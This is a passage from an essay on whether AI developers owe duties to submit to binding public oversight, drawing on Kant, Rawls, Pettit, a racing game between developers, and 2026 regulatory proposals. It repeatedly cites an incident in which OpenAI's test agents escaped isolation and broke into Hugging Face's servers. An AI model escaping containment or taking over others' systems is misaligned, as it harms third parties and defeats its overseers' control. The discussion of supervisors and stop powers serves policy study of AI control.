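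In 2017, France turned part of this responsibility into law by requiring its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by their subsidiaries and suppliers. Parliament also wanted to fine companies that did not comply, but the Constitutional Council struck out the fines because terms such as "human rights" were too vague to support a punishment. The Council let people who were harmed continue to seek compensation. So a duty that is too vague to enforce with fines may still be definite enough to support a claim for compensation.

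The European Union followed in 2024 with a directive on due diligence, meaning the checks a company makes to find and prevent such harms. It originally covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. In February 2026 the EU raised these limits, to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion according to LexBlog. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover inside it is high enough. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 18 March, and member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the due-diligence changes into national law. A directive normally binds companies only through such national laws, so the European duty will not be enforceable in practice for some time.

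The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the amendments a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark for corporate accountability. Both descriptions seem fair. The Guiding Principles apply to every company, while the directive covers only the very largest. It also focuses on a company's own operations, its suppliers and the distribution of its products, and largely ignores what customers do with them. This makes some sense for a shoe manufacturer, but much of the harm from a chatbot happens when people use it.

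Atkin dropped the command to love because no court could apply it, whereas the EU raised its thresholds mainly to spare companies expense. Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026) describes the purpose as reducing burdens and limiting the effect on smaller firms. Like New York's revenue threshold, the new thresholds affect which companies the law can compel without changing which ones have the moral duty.

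### Could others have compelled OpenAI?

OpenAI's duty to contain its agents passes all four tests. The people whose systems the agents might reach had a claim to reasonable care. An engineer can follow the instruction "Isolate the agents, and stop the test if they get out." Agents that can take control of other companies' servers are dangerous enough to justify coercion, and OpenAI could hardly have rejected the principle, since it already meant to isolate the agents. So a body with the right authority could have compelled OpenAI to contain them, although no institution had created the duty.

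Punishing OpenAI afterwards is harder to justify if no law had warned it of the penalty. Requiring it to pay for the damage is easier to justify, because someone has to bear the cost and OpenAI caused the damage. For example, in Donoghue v Stevenson, Stevenson faced a claim over a ginger beer that Donoghue said she had drunk almost four years before Lord Atkin described the duty Stevenson owed her.

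## Why might enforcement need a public authority?

OpenAI's duty to contain its agents was suitable for enforcement, but that did not entitle just anyone to enforce it. If Hugging Face had sent engineers to switch off OpenAI's servers, or a rival developer had tried to fine it, OpenAI could reasonably have asked what right they had to do so. This suggests a second route to binding oversight, in which developers have a duty to help create a common authority and then submit to it. This route does not depend on enforcing each duty separately.

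### Kant on private judgment

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant asks what people would lack if they had rights but no state. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Force and Freedom* (2009), reads him as describing three problems. Suppose a developer and a hospital operate without a government. The developer wants to test its agents behind a software barrier, but the hospital thinks the test computers should have no connection to the outside world.

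If either the hospital or the developer could decide the matter alone, the other would be subject to its will. They are equals, so neither can make law for the other. Kant thinks only a will shared by everyone could make law for them, which is why people need a legislature. The two may also agree that the developer must take reasonable care but disagree about whether a software barrier is reasonable, and then they need a judge. Even if they agree about that too, neither can be sure the other will keep to the agreement unless somebody has the power to enforce it.

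On Kant's account, even a conscientious developer and a conscientious hospital would have the same dispute, because each would act on its own honest opinion. He concludes that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must set up public law together and may force others to join. This applies to a developer whose agents can reach any computer on the internet, because it cannot avoid affecting others.

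A century before Kant, John Locke gave a different answer: without a state, everyone may punish people who violate the law of nature. This seems right about some cases. A hospital does not need a court to confirm that agents are stealing its records or to let it shut them out. Kant can accept this, since he was writing mainly about property and thinks our right to our own person does not depend on a state. But self-defence justifies acting only while the attack lasts. Inspecting a company's training runs, deciding how strong its isolation must be and fining it for falling short all involve questions on which honest people disagree. Kant's argument is most convincing for these tasks, which make up most of what an overseer of AI would do.

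### The natural duty of justice

Rawls reaches a similar conclusion without Kant's theory of property. He thinks people have a natural duty of justice as well as a duty not to injure others. This duty of justice requires them to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. Where such institutions do not exist yet, it requires people to help establish them, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves".

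A developer therefore has to obey a fair reporting law even if it lobbied against it. It does not have to support every bill, since it may honestly think a particular bill is unfair or useless. But it would breach the duty if it opposed every proposal, offered no alternative and then defended its conduct by pointing out that no law forbade it.

A. John Simmons raised the best-known objection in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagines an institute that is set up to help philosophers and sends every philosopher a bill. A philosopher who never joined does not seem to owe it anything, however fair its rules are. If we must support just institutions because they are just, an Italian also has as much reason to support Denmark's institutions as Italy's. The natural duty cannot explain why she is tied to one state in particular. Nor does it determine whether California, France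 or Japan may inspect a developer.

Jeremy Waldron defends the natural duty in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) by arguing that an institution does justice among a limited set of people, roughly those who would otherwise come into conflict. These people must cooperate with it, while outsiders only have to avoid undermining it. Danish courts settle disputes among people who live in Denmark, so an Italian living in Italy need not help pay for them, but she should not bribe their judges. On this view, philosophers have no duty to cooperate with the institute, because they do not need it to settle what they owe one another.

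Waldron's reply works well for people who share a river or a road. It is harder to apply to a developer in San Francisco, whose AI agents can endanger a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Oakland. The developer might come into conflict with people anywhere in the world, and no institution covers them all. The state where a developer trains its models probably has the strongest claim to supervise the training, because that state's officials can enter the building and stop the work. France can still set conditions for selling the model there.

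Simmons's objection also has less force against companies than against people. Nobody chooses where to be born, but a company applies to a state to be incorporated and receives benefits such as limited liability. Simmons accepts that consent can create obligations. He also thinks that people without political obligations still have natural duties not to harm others.

### Living at a company's discretion

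The republican tradition in philosophy defines freedom as not being under anyone's unchecked power. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, discusses a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him in *Republicanism* (1997). The slave is still unfree, because he can do what he wants only as long as the master allows it. Pettit calls this condition domination.

A developer that treats everyone well may still dominate them if nobody can make it continue to do so. This explains why even a careful company needs outside control, which an argument from harm does not explain. It also explains why voluntary restraint is an incomplete remedy. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides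 what counts as satisfied. A republican would make the same complaint even if Anthropic's judgment were excellent.

Critics of Pettit point out that three strong neighbours could band together and overpower me, so on his account perhaps everyone is dominated everywhere. A law can't remove the neighbours' ability to do this, but it can ensure that they would be held accountable if they did. Holding a developer accountable would require inspectors who can see what it is doing and courts that can impose consequences. Someone would also have to be able to check the inspectors, or people would gain little from the arrangement.

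### "Our rivals would build it anyway"

Developers often say they cannot slow down because a rival would overtake them. Suppose two developers can each either hold back until their safety work is ready or race ahead. The numbers are the developers' gains, with the first developer's listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| First developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

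If the rival holds back, the first developer gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the first developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the first developer either way, and the same is true for the rival. They end up with 1 each, although both would get 4 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

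Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for racing. A developer that races gets 3 instead of 5 if the other holds back, and −1 instead of 1 if the other races. Holding back is now better in both cases, so both developers hold back, neither is penalized, and each gets 4. But the penalty deters a developer only if it thinks the regulator will detect racing more than half the time, because racing undetected gains it 1 whatever its rival does.

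A law may be unnecessary if racing alone is less profitable than holding back together. Suppose a lone racer gets only 3, perhaps because customers distrust a company that cut corners. A developer that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It races only if it fears that the rival will. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Reliable assurance that the rival will hold back could therefore be enough.

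Assurance gets harder with more companies. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and any one of them could spoil the result for everyone else by racing. If the developer gives each rival an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is 59 per cent, just enough for the developer to hold back too. At 85 per cent each, the chance falls to 44 per cent and the developer races, even though it trusts each of them fairly well.

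The table shows why developers race, but it doesn't excuse them, because it leaves out everyone they put at risk. We would not excuse a haulage company for sending out lorries with worn brakes just because its competitors did the same. Competition is also no excuse whenever a precaution would put a developer at little disadvantage. OpenAI could have isolated its agents properly without falling far behind anyone, and its rivals' carelessness would not have put its agents on Hugging Face's servers.

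The excuse has more force when a company is deciding whether to train a dangerous model at all. If a rival will release an equally dangerous one next week, the company may lose a great deal by holding back and protect hardly anyone. Kant seems to offer some support for the excuse, since he writes that nobody is obliged to refrain from taking another person's possessions if that person gives no assurance of similar restraint. But he was writing about possessions and did not mean that people may endanger one another's lives. He also thought that people who lack assurance have a duty to create it. A developer that says "we would slow down if the others had to" has given a reason for a law that makes the others slow down, and it cannot consistently oppose such a law. It also cannot easily claim that supporting the law would be too great a sacrifice, because in the example a law that binds both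 developers raises each one's gain from 1 to 4.

### Developers who ask for a law

Many people in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competitive pressure discourages each company, and each country, from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace for everyone.

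Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for binding rules in June. He compared AI models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that the release of models that do not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He thought every developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

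Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and would need government support. So even companies that trust one another may need a public authority, at least to permit them to cooperate.

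On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

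Amodei welcomed the September pledge at the White House but argued, InfoCom reports, that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. According to the news site El Balad, he wrote that only a legal requirement can ensure that every company complies.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published a shorter post the same day. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes their call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", since an AI far beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. El Balad reports that they want every leading company to commit not to develop a model in a way that takes control of the future away from humanity. They also want common safety standards that do not disadvantage more cautious companies.

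Amodei is right that only a law can do this if a lone racer gains as much as in the first table, because every developer would then have a reason to break a pledge. If a lone racer gains less, promises might work, provided that companies can check whether their rivals are keeping them. The belief that AI may soon speed up its own development is a reason to expect the first case, because a short lead could then grow quickly.

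Developers can restrain themselves before a law passes. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and barred each new leading model from capabilities research for its first 14 days. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can audit the delay. If rivals cannot observe a developer's restraint, it gives them no more reason to hold back. Embedded evaluators could change this, and Amodei calls them the key step in making such commitments verifiable.

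Some critics think his proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The natural duty of justice requires developers to support fair rules, but people can reasonably disagree about which rules are fair, so the duty does not settle whether a speed limit or a ban is better.

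### Who may oversee?

A body may be good at making rules and still have no right to impose them. If a traffic engineer posted her own speed limits on her street, drivers would be free to ignore them, even if they were better than the council's. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce rules for others, and developers lack it when they decide how much danger other people must accept.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that private companies' rules lack authorship by a political community. Companies can copy public institutions by publishing their rules, hearing appeals and giving reasons. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company applies its rules, but not its authority to make them.

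Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful. This differs from having a right to rule, since people may accept an unjust king's rule as rightful or distrust a fair court. But his argument applies to both. A company that makes rules for the public without authority from the public lacks a right to do so, and people who notice this are less likely to accept the rules.

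Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its AI model Claude to have. Abiri praises the document's seriousness and openness but denies that publishing it gives Anthropic any democratic authority. He also describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles. Their version overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri says the later constitution does not mention the experiment.

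The experiment shows that public participation is practical, but not whose participation would confer authority. The thousand Americans who took part were not elected, and Claude has users in dozens of countries. A developer also needs no public mandate to choose a chatbot's manners, but it does not get to decide how much risk the chatbot may create for outsiders. The case for public authorship is strongest for decisions whose effects people cannot avoid by choosing another product.

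Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a model. They find that the evaluators lack three features of bank supervision: funding that the supervised company cannot choose to withhold, the ability to move step by step from a question to a warning to an order, and the power to intervene, for instance by freezing a product. For the decisions that matter most, they propose putting an independent team inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund. The team could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive.

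Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract, because companies can sign one before a legislature acts. The stops on training and release would take effect only once enough developers had signed, as with many treaties, so that the first to sign would not be penalised. This would give each company some of the assurance it lacks in the game. But they concede that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They therefore think that lasting oversight needs a statute with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

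A contract also has a problem of legitimacy. A developer that signs one gives the supervisor authority over itself, so the supervisor may tell it to stop. But the hospitals and others at risk have signed nothing, so the supervisor has no authority to accept a risk on their behalf. A legislature has a better claim to do that, at least for the people it represents.

Such a supervisor might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since an outsider could have misread the signs in May just as OpenAI's staff did. But the supervisor would have had the authority to stop the test, and its staff's pay and promotion would not have depended on the test going ahead.

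### Capture and abuse

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators of frontier AI are especially open to capture because so many of the experts they need have worked for the companies or hope to.

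Another worry is who benefits from regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that the largest developers can most easily absorb the costs of oversight, and insist that companies must not write the rules. A company's interest in a law is a good reason not to let that company draft the details, even though it doesn't make the law bad.

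Some designs would make capture more damaging. Sam Liccardo, a member of Congress, proposes that a federal centre identify the industry's best safety practices. A model that met them in some category of risk would be protected from state-law liability in that category. He thinks competition would keep raising the standard. But a whole industry can be careless, like the tug owners who supplied no radios, and an injured person could then lose her claim because the regulator had set the standard too low. Amodei argues instead, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with a safety law should not shield companies from liability, and that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules. Courts and states could then still act if the federal regulator failed.

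Capture is therefore a better reason to have more than one body overseeing developers than to have none, since a company that answers to nobody decides everything in its own interest anyway. A regulator can also fail by being timid. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them.

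The opposite danger is that a state uses its power too freely. Le Pogam mainly objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch. Amodei had acknowledged in June that governments have "grave powers" and that it is usually best if they do not use them too hastily. His company, Anthropic, had already been in a dispute with the US government. In February, as Abiri recounts, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. If officials could also have halted Anthropic's training runs, they could have made a much stronger threat.

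Abiri concludes that such questions belong to public institutions and should not depend on one chief executive's courage. But a public institution made the demand. Kant's argument requires law that everyone can share, and courts as well as an executive, so it does not support giving power to whichever officials hold office. Pettit likewise thinks a state that nobody can check dominates its citizens just as a master would.

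One safeguard is to give an overseer only the power to stop things. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an action but could not run the government. Such an overseer could not order Anthropic to build a weapon, but it could still threaten to block a model until Anthropic agreed to build one. The law should therefore list the grounds for a stop and allow a quick appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep emergency stops short unless an independent body extends them. These limits would sometimes delay a justified stop, but without them a developer would have good reason to fear the authority it is supposed to help create.

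### Rivals beyond the law's reach

No authority covers every developer. Suppose a law imposes the penalty of 2 on one developer but cannot reach its foreign rival. The first developer holds back and gets 0, while the rival races and gets 5. Without the law, each would have got 1. This is the strongest version of the rivals excuse, and American developers who use it usually cite China.

According to InfoCom, Amodei answers that stricter chip export controls would preserve the American lead and give developers time to be careful. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A single 90-day wait is shorter than that lead, but if every new model were delayed the full 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after about two models unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

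Kant faced the same difficulty with states, which also have no common authority over them. His argument seems to require a world government, but he feared that one would become despotic or be too large to govern. He settled for a congress of states that any member could leave. On that model, countries would have to rely on assurance, since nobody could impose the penalty.

Rivals have sometimes agreed to inspections even though neither had authority over the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspection would be harder for AI, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile base and a stolen model fits on a few disks. It would work best if it revealed cheating early enough for the other side to respond, which would also reduce what one side could gain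 by racing ahead alone.

A national law can do a good deal even before there is an agreement with a foreign rival's government. Many precautions, such as isolating a test network or notifying the victims when an AI system escapes, hardly affect who is ahead, so a government has no reason to leave them to the developer's discretion because of foreign competition. That competition can excuse a developer only from restraint that would significantly reduce the lead, and a developer that uses this excuse should support efforts to reach an agreement.
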